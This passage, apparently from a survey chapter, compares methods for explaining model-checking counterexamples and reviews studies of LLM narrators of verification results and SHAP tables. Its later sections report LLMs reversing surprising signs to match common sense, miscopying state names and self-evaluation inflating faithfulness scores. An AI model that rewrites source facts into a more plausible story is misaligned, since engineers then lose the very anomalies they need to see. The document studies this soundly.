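To compare methods, Groce used a score proposed by Renieris and Reiss, who had developed a way to locate faults by comparing test runs. Imagine a programmer who starts with the lines in a report and reads outwards, following the connections between lines that depend on each other, until they reach the faulty line. The score is the share of the program they don't have to read, so a score near 1 is very good and 0 is useless. These are the averages for five faulty versions of the TCAS component, which has 173 lines:

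| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Counterexample with no explanation | 0.42 |
| Renieris and Reiss, two variants | 0.31 and 0.48 |
| Groce and Visser | 0.59 |
| Nearest run | 0.61 |
| Nearest run, sliced | 0.18 |
| Nearest run with added assumptions, sliced | 0.91 |

The score of 0.61 is misleadingly high. In four of the five versions, the report included the faulty line only because the changed input happened to affect a value computed there. Slicing removed the line, as it should have, and the score for those versions fell to zero.

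The 0.91 depends on human help, because the same four versions needed an added assumption. A program could in principle generate most of these assumptions from the form of the property, but one version also needed the assumption that TCAS was switched on, which requires some knowledge of the system. The comparison with Groce and Visser's tool isn't entirely fair, because their tool ran out of memory on one version, which counted as zero, and needed a narrower range of inputs based on CBMC's counterexamples.

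The score also assumes a programmer who recognizes a faulty line on sight, and in a large program almost any short report scores well. Groce's test used a fault in nearly 3,000 lines of code from µC/OS-II, an operating system kernel. The counterexample scored 0.97 and the explanation 0.99, although the counterexample was over 450 lines long and the explanation only four. The fault was a missing "return" statement, which no method of this kind can point to, but the explanation identified the branch where it belonged.

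Groce also tried combining the two searches into one that looked directly for the shortest explanation, but this lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.55. In one TCAS version, the search changed an input so that the system gave no advice. The explanation was very short only because slicing had removed most of the differences between two very dissimilar runs. A narrator that looked for the shortest story would be prone to the same mistake.

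Another experiment allowed the solver to break the program's own rules. In the gate example, the solver could then put the gate down in state 4, when the train is on the crossing. The distance would be 1, but the explanation would only restate the property. In Groce's tests, explanations of this kind scored worse than the plain counterexample in three of six cases.

Even when the rules are respected, several passing runs can tie for nearest, and the tool picks one arbitrarily. If a program has no passing runs, the tool has nothing to compare the failing run with. The distance d also counts every difference equally, though a person might care far more about some than others. Groce tried weighting changes to inputs 100 times as heavily as other changes, which made one TCAS explanation worse and hardly affected the rest.

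### Which values make the formula false

Finding the nearest run requires the model of the system, but the method Beer, Ben-David and colleagues describe in *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* uses only the trace and the formula. It is meant for a verification engineer who wrote the property but didn't design the system. Before asking why the system misbehaved, the engineer needs to know when the property failed and which part of it was false. The program shows this by marking values in the trace with red dots.

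The gate property is equivalent to "always, either no train is on the crossing or the gate is down". The definition of a cause has three parts:

1. A value is a bottom value if it pushes the formula towards false. A variable that appears without a negation has a bottom value when it is false, and a negated variable has one when it is true. Here, "a train is on the crossing" being true and "the gate is down" being false are bottom values.
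2. A value is critical if switching it alone means that the trace, up to its first failure, no longer shows the formula to be false.
3. A value is a cause if it is critical already, or if it becomes critical after we switch some other bottom values in a way that leaves the formula false.

The first failure is in state 4. Taking the train off the crossing or putting the gate down in that state would remove the failure, so both values are critical and get a dot. The gate is also up in states 0 to 3, but changing that makes no difference because no train is on the crossing. The sensor and the order don't appear in the formula, so they can't get a dot.

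Part 3 deals with failures that have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the property also required flashing warning lights, and the lights were off in state 4. Lowering the gate alone wouldn't fix the failure, and neither would turning on the lights alone, so neither would count as a cause under a simple counterfactual test. Beer and colleagues' definition lets us turn on the lights first. The formula is still false, but the gate is now critical, so it counts as a cause. The lights count for the same reason.

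The idea comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, the bottle would still have broken, because Billy's rock would have hit it. But if we suppose Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Beer and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation that may mark extra values but never misses a cause. It gave the exact answer for the three formulas they report, which were based on real specifications. It took under a second on short traces, but 70 seconds on one trace of 1,000 states. IBM built the dots into its verification platform, RuleBase PE, where they appear on every counterexample. Beer and colleagues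 write that the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they base this on experience and user feedback, not measurements.

For the gate, the dots explain why the trace violates the formula, while Groce's three differences explain why the system produced the trace. Knowing that a train was there and the gate was up is little help to an engineer who wants to repair the crossing. But the gate property is unusually simple. In one of Beer and colleagues' examples, a new transaction must not start until the previous one has reported its status and the system is ready. With a formula like that, just finding the failure in the trace takes some work.

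Some properties compare several runs, so their counterexamples contain more than one trace. Coenen et al. (2022) developed a technique for also finding actual causes in these counterexamples.

### Following a value back through the system

An engineer who has the dots will usually want to know where the marked values came from. *Oeritte* (Ovsiannikova, Buzhinsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for tracing them through function-block diagrams, in which boxes compute outputs from inputs and wires carry the results to other boxes. The tool first explains why the formula failed, using an algorithm that builds on Beer and colleagues' work. The engineer then clicks on a value, and the tool traces it backwards through the diagram.

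The crossing's controller would have an AND block with two inputs, "train near" and "sensor working". Its output would pass through one delay to become the order and through another to set the gate. Starting from the gate in state 4, the tool would work backwards like this:

1. The gate is up in state 4 because the order in state 3 was "raise".
2. The order in state 3 was "raise" because the AND block's output was false in state 2.
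3. That output was false because "sensor working" was false. "Train near" was true, so it can't explain a false output.

The result contains the same three values as Groce's comparison, but the tool needs no second run. The search doesn't reach the slower train because it follows only the wires that lead to the gate. If the engineer clicked on the train's position instead, the search would stop immediately, since the position comes from outside the controller.

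Ovsiannikova and colleagues define a cause as a minimal set of values that is enough to produce the value in question. This differs from a counterfactual definition. Suppose the sensor fails when no train is near. Both inputs to the AND block are then false, so changing either one alone would not change the output. By their definition, each false input is still a cause, because it is enough on its own to make the output false.

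Sufficiency can also produce odd results. If a block combines a signal with its own negation using AND, the output is always false, but the tool still reports the signal's current value as a cause. The researchers acknowledge that this is counterintuitive.

The tool was tried on a model of a nuclear power plant's protection system. The counterexample had only three steps, but each contained 375 variables. The property required that the command to lower the control rods stop when an operator pressed reset and it was safe to do so. The explanation of the formula showed only that the command was still active. Tracing the command back through the diagram showed that, in the last step, it didn't depend on the reset at that moment, because earlier signals had locked a memory block in its active state.

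The tool's developers did this analysis themselves, so it doesn't show that other engineers would find the fault faster. Kaleeswaran and colleagues reviewed 116 publications on explaining counterexamples and found a lack of user studies throughout the field.

### Forced and avoidable steps

Jin, Ravi and Somenzi treated a failure as a game in which the environment tries to force an error and the system tries to avoid it. According to Ball and colleagues, the method divides a trace into fated segments, where progress towards the error is unavoidable, and free segments, which contain choices that might have prevented the error.

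To apply this to the crossing, we have to decide who controls what. Suppose the environment controls the train and the system controls the sensor. Until state 2, the system can prevent the failure by keeping the sensor working. Once the sensor has failed in state 2, the gate will be up in state 4 whatever the system does, and the environment can send the train onto the crossing. The sensor's failure is therefore the last avoidable event.

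Now suppose the system can hold trains at a signal but cannot control the sensor, which depends on the weather. The system can keep the train waiting in state 3 until the gate is down, so failure is not inevitable until the train moves. The last avoidable event is the train entering the crossing. The trace is the same in both cases, but moving the boundary between system and environment changes the identified cause from the sensor to the train.

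### The culprit depends on the question

Here is what each method picks out from the gate trace:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which lines run in no passing run? | Ball and colleagues | None |
| Which steps occur in no passing run, if values count too? | Ball and colleagues, variant | The train enters the crossing, and everything after |
| What separates similar failing and passing runs? | Groce and Visser | The sensor fails in state 2 |
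| What is the smallest change that avoids the failure? | Groce | The train arrives later |
| What is the smallest change if the train still arrives in state 4? | Groce, with an assumption | The sensor works, so the order and the gate change |
| Which values make the formula false? | Beer and colleagues | The train is on the crossing and the gate is up |
| What produced the gate's position? | Ovsiannikova and colleagues | The sensor failed, so the order was "raise" |
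| What was the last avoidable event? | Jin, Ravi and Somenzi | The sensor's failure or the train's entry, depending on who controls them |

A narrator could write a true sentence from any of these answers except the first. But a sentence beginning "The failure occurred because" doesn't show which question it answers. The statement that the property failed because the train arrived in state 4 passes Lewis's test, but it emphasizes the wrong event for a maintenance engineer. "The gate was up because the sensor had missed the train two states earlier" is better for that reader because it names both what is being explained and its cause. This applies whether a template or an LLM writes the sentence.

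The real mistake may be the controller's second rule, which none of the answers mentions. The rule treats a failed sensor like an empty track and orders the gate up. A safer design would lower the gate whenever the sensor stopped working. The methods can't produce this fix because they examine runs or values under the existing rules. At most, they can direct attention to the right place, as Groce's comparison does by including the order in state 3. An engineer still has to ask why a failed sensor leads to the order "raise".

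### When a property holds because nothing tests it

A model checker's result can also mislead when there is no counterexample. Suppose a mistake in the model of the crossing means that trains approach but never arrive. The model checker will correctly report that the gate property holds, because "whenever a train is on the crossing, the gate is down" can't be false if no train is ever on the crossing. The property would hold even if the gate never came down.

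Here the property holds vacuously. A narrator that writes "The property holds" reports the result accurately, but most readers will conclude that the gate works. With the slower train in Groce's comparison, the property also held vacuously in a single state, state 4, where the gate was allowed to be up because no train was on the crossing.

One way to detect the problem is to replace "the gate is down" with "the gate is up" and run the model checker again. If both versions hold, no train ever reaches the crossing. Another way is to have the model checker search for a run in which a train reaches the crossing. Vacuity checks like these are standard in industrial model checkers.

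A vacuous result isn't always a mistake. If signals keep trains apart, "whenever two trains are on the crossing, the alarm sounds" should hold vacuously. The narrator should therefore report vacuity without presenting it as an error, for example by writing "The property holds, but in this model no train ever reaches the crossing."

A vacuity check won't reveal every gap between the model and the real crossing. If the model left out the rule that the sensor can fail, the gate would always be down in time, and the property would hold without being vacuous.

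## Writing a counterexample up as text

Finding the cause of a failure is only part of a narrator's job, and most research on explaining counterexamples never gets as far as writing sentences. Kaleeswaran and colleagues sorted the 116 publications in their review by the form of the explanation:

| Form of explanation | Publications |
|---|---|
| Diagrams, graphs or animations | 54 |
| A shortened or otherwise modified trace | 35 |
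| Text | 17 |
| Tables | 5 |
| Tables with diagrams | 5 |

Even 17 is a high count, because it includes tools that highlight a faulty line in a program. Only five publications produced structured English, which has a fixed set of sentence forms. Of the 97 publications that included an evaluation, six tested the explanations on users. The review searched for publications in February 2021, so it doesn't cover LLM narrators.

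Text can be the better choice even when a picture is possible. According to the review, van den Berg and colleagues considered animating counterexamples for railway signalling. The animation would have shown two trains on the same stretch of track, and viewers might have mistaken that for the error, so they decided to use sentences instead.

### Choosing a template by the type of property

Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, describe a narrator that chooses a template according to the form of the property. Their example is a washing machine. The property is that in every state, either the error code is 0 or the machine is in its error state. The model checker returns this counterexample, shown without the variables that don't matter:

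| State | Load | Machine | Error code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.1 | empty | starting a phase | 0 |
| 31.2 | overloaded | error state | 4 |
| 31.3 | loaded | checking the door | 4 |

The narrator has a library of entries, each with a pattern and a template. The entry for this property has the pattern `AG({E}{1,eq,x,y} | {E}{2,eq,x,y})`. AG means "in every state of every run", the bar means "or", and each `{E}` matches one equation, storing its two sides as x and y. The pattern matches any property that requires every state to satisfy at least one of two equations. An entry can also set conditions on the trace, so a property that can fail in several ways can have a template for each kind of failure.

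The template is ordinary text with slots in it. There are five kinds of slot:

| Slot | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| E | An equation or other comparison from the property, or one side of it |
| O | A larger part of the property, joined by a word such as "and" or "or" |
| S | The number of a state, or the values in it |
| C | A stretch of the trace |
| DSE | Hand-written wording for a value or a part of the property |

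For the washing machine, the result is roughly: "Either the error code should be 0 or the machine should be in the error state. In state 31.3 neither is true, because the error code is 4 and the machine is checking the door."

That is accurate, and much easier to read than the raw trace. But it doesn't mention that someone had just removed some of the laundry, or that the machine then left its error state without resetting the code. An engineer needs that information to repair the machine. The template can't supply it because it reports only the values of the property's variables in one state.

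When no pattern matches, the program reports that it found none. An LLM narrator would almost always produce an explanation, whether or not it had a sound basis for one.

Hand-written entries can still be wrong. Moreira and Campos's example file has two special wordings for a failed "or". In one, the error code is not 0 and yet the machine is in the error state. In the other, the machine is in the error state and yet the code is 0. Both describe states in which the property holds, so this polarity error would make either wording false for every counterexample. It doesn't affect the published explanation, because the program uses the first matching entry, which doesn't contain these wordings.

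### The gate trace in a template

The same method can explain the gate trace from the railway crossing. We need a new entry with "if … then" in place of "or", plus wording for each half of the property. If we copy the rest of the washing-machine template, the result is:

"If a train is on the crossing, the gate should be down. In state 5 this does not hold, because the train is on the crossing and the gate is down."

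This contradicts itself. The slot for the state number, `{S}{1,invert,sv}`, selects the last state. A counterexample to this kind of property usually stops at the violation, as the washing-machine trace does, but the gate trace continues for one more state, and by then the gate has come down.

The language can also search for the first state that meets a condition. With the condition "a train is on the crossing and the gate is not down", the search finds state 4, and the template can produce:

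"If a train is on the crossing, the gate should be down. In state 4 a train is on the crossing and the gate is up."

Beer and colleagues' red dots mark the same two facts. To mention the sensor, we could add a slot for the first state where it has failed. But whoever writes the template would have to know in advance that the sensor matters, and if the sensor had also failed harmlessly in state 0, the slot would report the wrong failure.

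It is safer to fill the slots with the output of an algorithm that has already found the cause. Groce's comparison, for example, supplies three changes for the template "Because [first change], [second change], so [third change]." The result is "Because the sensor failed in state 2, the order in state 3 was 'raise', so the gate was still up in state 4."

### Four sentences about a warehouse robot

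Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, deal with plans that involve chance. Their robot collects parts in a small warehouse and delivers them:

| | West | Centre | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Charging station | | Delivery area |
| Middle | | | |
| South | | Pick-up area | Human zone |

The robot chooses a direction in each cell, but it doesn't always move that way. If it chooses south at the charging station, it reaches the cell below with probability 0.9 and the cell to the east with probability 0.1. The property is that the robot enters the human zone with probability at most 0.3.

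A single path usually can't show that such a property fails, because each path has only a small probability. The counterexample here is instead a six-cell part of the warehouse, with one action chosen for each cell, in which the total probability of reaching the human zone is above 0.3.

Every sentence has the form "The robot [action] when [condition]." With five actions and twelve conditions, there are 60 possible sentences. Describing each of the six cells separately takes six sentences. Feng and colleagues' program looks for the counterexample and the shortest description at the same time. It minimizes the number of sentences under these constraints:

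- The probability of reaching the human zone from the charging station is greater than 0.3.
- The probability for each cell is consistent with those of the cells the robot might reach next. If the robot moves south from the charging station, for instance, p(station) ≤ 0.9 × p(cell below) + 0.1 × p(cell to the east).
- At least one sentence covers the action chosen in each cell.

The program then puts the sentences in an order that follows the robot's route. The shortest description has four:

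| The robot … | when it is … |
|---|---|
| moves south | north of the pick-up area |
| moves east | west of the pick-up area |
| moves north | in the pick-up area |
| stops | in the human zone |

The first of these replaces three separate sentences, because the robot moves south in three cells that are all north of the pick-up area.

Feng and colleagues define an explanation as sound if each sentence matches what the robot does in at least one cell of the counterexample, and as complete if exactly one sentence describes each cell. The four sentences meet both definitions but can still mislead. On the map, the charging station is both north and west of the pick-up area, so a reader could conclude that the robot moves south from there or that it moves east. The program avoids the conflict only because its model labels the station as north of the pick-up area but not as west of it. Feng and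 colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the robot may not take the stated action everywhere the condition is true.

The sentences also leave out how the robot gets into the human zone. None of the intended moves leads there, so the robot must enter it when a move goes wrong, but the sentences mention neither the wrong moves nor their probability. The explanation therefore omits the reason the property fails, even though it is complete by the paper's definition.

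We can describe the crossing's controller in the same style. If the conditions may mention only the train and the sensor, the shortest description of the gate trace has three sentences, such as these:

- The controller orders "raise" next when no train is near.
- The controller orders "raise" next when the sensor has failed.
- The controller orders "lower" next when the sensor is working.

Each sentence is sound, but the last one is false for states 0 and 1, where the sensor is working and the next order is "raise". The sentence about the failed sensor is the most useful of the three because it states the rule that a designer ought to question. The text from Moreira and Campos's method doesn't mention that rule.

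### An LLM narrator on eight hardware failures

Little research has been done so far on using LLMs to narrate counterexamples. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers published between 2022 and April 2026. It found that few researchers had used LLMs to automate any part of model checking, and most of the papers are about writing formal models, not explaining results.

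*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, University of Edinburgh, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight counterexamples from four hardware designs, including a video controller and a serial-port receiver. In hardware, each state of a trace corresponds to a clock cycle, the variables are signals, and engineers write the properties as assertions.

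For each case, the researchers wrote down the failing cycle, the key signals and the mechanism of the failure before running the model. They then checked these reference answers in a second, blind pass. An explanation counted as faithful only if it met four yes-or-no criteria:

| Criterion | First prompt | Refined prompt | Refined prompt, with hints for two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cycle | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
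| Right signal | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Right mechanism | 5 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| No unsupported claims about signals | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| All four | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |

The perfect scores for signals are encouraging, but the model chose from a short list, not from every signal in the design. Before calling the model, the program extracted the failed assertion, a short slice of the trace and the most relevant signal changes.

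With the first prompt, five explanations were unfaithful, and two of those gave both the wrong cycle and the wrong mechanism. The mechanism errors included labels that were too broad, such as "timing error" when the trace supported something more specific. On longer traces, the model sometimes gave the cycle where signals first diverged instead of the one where the assertion failed.

### When did it fail?

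For the gate trace, the same error would be to answer "state 2", when the sensor fails, instead of "state 4", when the property is violated.

Whether "state 2" is wrong depends on the rest of the sentence. "The property failed in state 2" is false, because no train was on the crossing then, but "the problem began in state 2" is true and would be more useful to someone repairing the crossing than a report about state 4. The model's output may answer the question "where did this run go wrong?", which is close to the question Groce's comparison is used to answer.

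The error still matters, because an engineer who looks up the failing cycle and finds every assertion still satisfied will waste time and may stop trusting the explanation. Even if the marking scheme had counted every cycle as correct, the first prompt would have scored at most 5 of 8 because it got three mechanisms wrong.

The refined prompt stated the failing cycle and described each class of mechanism more clearly. The score of 6 of 6 for cycles therefore shows only that the LLM can repeat a number from its prompt, and leaves untested whether it can find the failure in a trace. Supplying the cycle is sensible engineering, since the model checker already reports it and the LLM doesn't have to guess. A better prompt might ask for both the cycle where the fault occurred and the cycle where the property failed, as in "The sensor missed the train in state 2, and the property failed in state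 4."

Eight cases can show that an error occurs, but not how often. By a standard calculation, a result of 3 out of 8 is compatible with a true success rate between about 9% and 76%. The absence of invented signals is also weak evidence, because a narrator that invented a signal in a quarter of its explanations would still have a one-in-ten chance of inventing none in eight.

The researchers also refined the prompt after seeing its errors on these cases, then tested it on six of the same cases. They gave hints for the two hardest, so they have no score for the refined prompt on those two without hints. All eight failures came from faults the researchers had deliberately inserted into the designs. They plan to test the narrator on failures from ordinary development, where the cause may be harder to isolate.

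### Copying errors in longer explanations

A larger test did find errors in names. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, gave four LLMs 420 verification results about financial workflows, including counterexamples that end in a loop. One LLM explained each result, and a second LLM, which saw only the explanation, tried to reconstruct the original. A program then compared the reconstruction with the original and counted it as a failure if even one fact was wrong.

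The best of the 16 pairings used Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles and passed 76.1% of the time. All the models tended to list the contents of the result in English, which led them to misspell the names of states, drop states from long lists, and assign states to the wrong part of the result. If the explanation wrongly places a looping state before the loop, the reader will think the system passes through that state once, when it returns there forever.

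The second LLM can misread a correct explanation, so 76.1% isn't exactly the narrator's accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a small model that copies state names from the source, and it reached 90.0%. But for the harder types of result, it made 37 attempts and used the reconstruction check to choose among them. With a single setting for every result, it passed 61.7%, which is worse than the best LLM pairing.

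In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) used a solver to find combinations of facts on which two formal versions of the same law disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned selected combinations into short scenarios for a legal expert to judge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether the scenarios matched the solver's facts. If a scenario doesn't match, the expert's verdict may be irrelevant to the disagreement.

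### Giving the model a causal graph

LLMs are less reliable when they have to work out the facts themselves. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) asked three models questions about planning problems like Feng's warehouse, such as which action is best in a given state. A model checker supplied the correct answers. The strongest model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized one passed 70%, and the smallest did worse than random guessing. An explanation of a plan depends on many facts like these, so it makes sense to compute them first and give them to the narrator.

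Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues (2025), in *FVDebug*, did this for hardware failures at the chip company NVIDIA. Starting from the failed assertion, their program repeatedly queries a commercial model checker for the cause of a signal's value. It links each value to the earlier values that produced it in a graph, much as Ovsiannikova and colleagues' tool traces values through a diagram. An LLM then looks for suspicious values in the graph, develops several explanations and proposes repairs.

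The researchers compared this with two simpler methods on 38 failures, using OpenAI's o3-mini throughout:

| Method | Score for the cause | Repaired at first attempt | Repaired within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the LLM directly | 0.783 | 23 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Give it the trace in order of time | 0.474 | 24 of 38 | 31 of 38 |
| FVDebug | 0.956 | 27 of 38 | 33 of 38 |

An LLM scored how well each system identified the cause by comparing the system's best explanation with the known answer, even if the system had ranked that explanation low. The repairs are firmer evidence because the researchers applied each one and reran the model checker. FVDebug's lead is much smaller on repairs. The two measures also rank some methods differently, since the trace in time order scored by far the lowest on the cause but led to more repairs than asking directly.

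On two harder failures from an open-source processor, FVDebug's score for finding the cause fell to 0.713, against 0.575 for asking directly. The researchers also tried it on two failures from production designs with over half a million lines of code each, and an expert judged that it had found the cause both times. Both faults were in the verification setup, not in the chip.

An explanation can score well for naming the right cause even if its reasoning is wrong. The paper prints a sample report on a circuit that adds up a series of inputs. The faulty line is `ready_add = valid_out | !valid_in`, where `|` means "or" and `!` means "not". One of the report's explanations correctly names this line, but states as evidence that the "or" prevented the addition because `valid_in` was 0. The LLM reversed the effect of the negation. When `valid_in` is 0, `!valid_in` is true, so `ready_add` is true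 as well.

The same line shows that LLM narrators, unlike the cause-finding algorithms, can question whether the code itself is right. When asked only whether the signal's behavior indicated a bug, the model calculated the signal's value, found that it matched the code and reported no problem. FVDebug's own prompt requires at least two arguments that a signal is suspicious and at least two that it isn't. With that prompt, the model questioned why the circuit should be ready to add without valid input, and it identified the line as the root cause. A similar prompt might lead an LLM to question why the crossing's controller raises the gate when the sensor fails.

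The requirement applies to every signal, so the model has to give reasons to suspect even those that work correctly. The requirement had a modest benefit in the experiment. Without it, FVDebug's score for the cause was almost the same, at 0.953, but it repaired 24 failures at the first attempt instead of 27.

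## Keeping the text true to a source that looks wrong

An LLM narrator that can question a line of code can also correct it when describing it. In the railway crossing model, the controller orders the gate up when a sensor fails. Designers of safety systems usually aim for the opposite, so an LLM might write "the sensor failed, so the controller lowered the gate as a precaution". That sentence describes a safer crossing than the source does and hides the rule that an engineer needs to change.

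A rule-based narrator can't make this mistake, because its template prints "raise" when the source contains "raise", and nothing in the program represents what gates normally do. An LLM's wording depends on both the source in the prompt and patterns in the training data. These usually match, but when the source is surprising they conflict, and the LLM sometimes follows the patterns instead of the source.

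The resulting errors fall on the surprising entries, which are often the reason for wanting an explanation. If a model has learned something absurd from bad data, a narrator could report 98 ordinary facts correctly, reverse the two odd ones, and leave the reader thinking that the model is sensible. These errors make the text more believable, whereas a "not" lost through clumsy grammar often produces a sentence that looks wrong.

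### A source with a sign for every entry

To measure the problem, researchers need sources that make every direction of influence explicit. Most of the evidence comes from tables produced by SHAP, a method that explains a single prediction by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs, or features. If we start from the average prediction and reveal one feature at a time, each feature moves the prediction up or down by an amount that depends on which features are already known. SHAP therefore averages each feature's effect over all possible combinations of known features. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

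Here is an invented table for a model that predicts whether a student will pass a course. The average prediction is 60%, and the features not shown cancel out.

| Rank | Feature | This student | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past class failures | 2 | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| 2 | Absences | 10 | 5.7 | −0.08 |
| 3 | Going out (1 to 5) | 4 | 3.1 | −0.05 |
| 4 | Weekend drinking (1 to 5) | 1 | 2.3 | +0.03 |

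The prediction is 60 + 12 − 8 − 5 + 3 = 62%. The first row is strange because having failed classes raised the student's predicted chance of passing. Perhaps someone coded the column backwards, or students with failures got extra tutoring. Either way, the people responsible for the model would want to know.

A SHAP table is a formal source, though not a proof. Its entries have an exact order, and each has an exact sign, so a program can score a text about the table for polarity errors and for one kind of misplaced emphasis.

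### Scoring a flawed narrative

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed three scores for such texts. A second LLM reads the narrative and lists each feature's rank, its sign and its value, if the narrative gives one. A program then compares the list with the table. Each score has the same form:

score = entries that match the table ÷ entries that the text states

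Suppose an LLM narrator writes this about the student:

"The model gives this student a 62% chance of passing. The two past failures had the largest effect, lowering the chance because they suggest gaps in knowledge. Going out often (4 out of 5) came next, followed by the 12 absences, and both also lowered it. Drinking little at weekends raised it slightly."

| Feature | Rank in text (table) | Sign in text (table) | Value in text (table) |
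|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 1 (1) | − (+) | 2 (2) |
| Going out | 2 (3) | − (−) | 4 (4) |
| Absences | 3 (2) | − (−) | 12 (10) |
| Weekend drinking | 4 (4) | + (+) | none (1) |
| **Score** | **2/4 = 0.50** | **3/4 = 0.75** | **2/3 = 0.67** |

The scoring takes off one point for each wrong feature, however important that feature is. Swapping absences with going out therefore loses two points out of four, while reversing the sign for past failures, the strangest and most important entry, loses only one. Simple arithmetic would have caught the reversal, because a value of −0.12 for past failures would make the prediction 38%, not 62%.

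### What happens when the signs are reversed

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had four LLMs explain predictions about football awards, credit risk and exam results, collecting 60 narratives from each model. They then reversed the order of the four features in the tables and flipped every sign, but kept the prompt the same. An altered table could imply that scoring five goals had reduced a team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award.

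If the LLMs had made mistakes at their usual rate, up to about 4% of the signs in the new narratives would have contradicted the altered table. The actual percentages were much higher. The ranges cover four runs.

| Model | Wrong signs, real table | Wrong signs, altered table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1–2% | 24–27% |
| Mistral Large | 0–2% | 15–18% |

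The models still correctly copied at least 97% of the values they stated, and they hardly ever restored the original order. This is probably because we can judge by common sense whether failing classes helps a student, but not whether absences matter more than going out. In the exam narratives, the models changed the sign back most often for past failures.

In this experiment, the LLMs' corrections happened to be right about the predictor because the researchers had falsified the tables. But the LLMs could not distinguish falsified tables from genuine ones, so they would presumably also "correct" a genuine table from a faulty predictor.

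The corrections also went in sensible directions, such as describing frequent nights out as bad for grades. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the sign of a SHAP value depends strongly on whether the feature is above or below its average, which largely fixes the direction of any correction in advance.

The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for a short reason for each influence, and it is hard to explain convincingly why scoring goals would count against a team. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that such requests push the model towards a more plausible story. Running the altered tables without asking for reasons would test this.

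Feature names may also matter. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) examined LLMs that classified financial data themselves and then reported which way each feature had pushed the result. Their reports often contradicted the SHAP values, apparently because the models relied on what a feature's name suggested. Asking for a rationale helped only a little, raising Gemma-2-9B's agreement from 50.0% to 57.2%. If the names cause the errors, a developer could give the narrator neutral ones, such as "feature A", and have a program restore the real names afterwards. The text would no longer offer reasons for a feature's effect, but the source table doesn't contain those reasons anyway.

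### Revising until the score is perfect

Another approach is to find the errors and return the text for revision. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tested this with five LLMs on 100 narratives from five datasets, the earlier three plus diabetes and stroke. An evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the text, and a program compares them with the SHAP table. The narrator then uses the feedback to revise the text up to twice.

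The simplest feedback only names the problem, for example that the sign for absences is wrong. In a second version, the feedback includes the correction. A third adds advice from another LLM on making the text more coherent. About 30 of the 100 narratives contained an error at the start, and these are the numbers left at the end:

| Model | Error named | Correction given | Correction and style advice |
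|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

In the best setting, feedback reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's unfaithful narratives from 30 to three, and the model reached a perfect score for signs. One of the initial narratives had described a lack of family support as bad for a student's chances when the table showed the opposite. Errors of this kind were rare after revision, so feedback seems able to overcome a model's expectations in most cases.

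Style advice undid much of the benefit. The adviser, whose only job was to make the text coherent, sometimes suggested grouping the positive factors together, which changed their apparent order of importance. It also sometimes suggested reversing an influence to fit common sense. Many products have a similar polishing step, which can bring back errors that an earlier check removed.

The adviser also made one very good suggestion, which was to write that a patient's below-average age of 29 had "paradoxically" raised the predicted risk of diabetes slightly. This wording keeps the sign of the effect and alerts the reader to the oddity, as a narrator should with any surprising entry.

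### Who marks the revisions?

The 90% figure depends on a score that also guided the revisions. The same LLM served as narrator and evaluator, so Claude's final texts were the ones in which Claude no longer found faults. If the evaluator misses an error, the narrator gets no feedback on it and the narrative counts as a success.

He and Martens left such misses out of their analysis because the evaluator in the 2024 study had flagged all 60 faulty narratives it was given. But those narratives came from tables with shuffled SHAP values, so most of them probably contained several errors, and the evaluator had to notice only one to flag each narrative. A single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text is harder to catch.

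Evaluators can also report errors that aren't there. When He and Martens allowed nine revisions instead of two, the evaluator still marked 27 narratives from the five models as unfaithful, but inspection showed that it had misread 23 of them. It often misread vague phrases such as "slightly" and "a minor boost", which don't establish which factor mattered more. Claude avoided some of these misreadings by writing "the second most impactful factor". This improved the score without correcting any error, though it probably also made the text clearer.

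Two other choices affect the result. He and Martens generated the starting narratives four times and kept the worst set, which left more room for improvement. They also changed the formula so that a value the text doesn't state counts as correct. The narrative about the student would then score 3/4 for values instead of 2/3. Under either formula, deleting "12" would raise this score to 1, even though the reader would learn less.

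A fairer test would use a separate evaluator for the final marks and check a sample by hand. It would also include narratives that the LLM revised without feedback, to show how much improvement comes from a second attempt alone.

### Wrong reasons for a refusal

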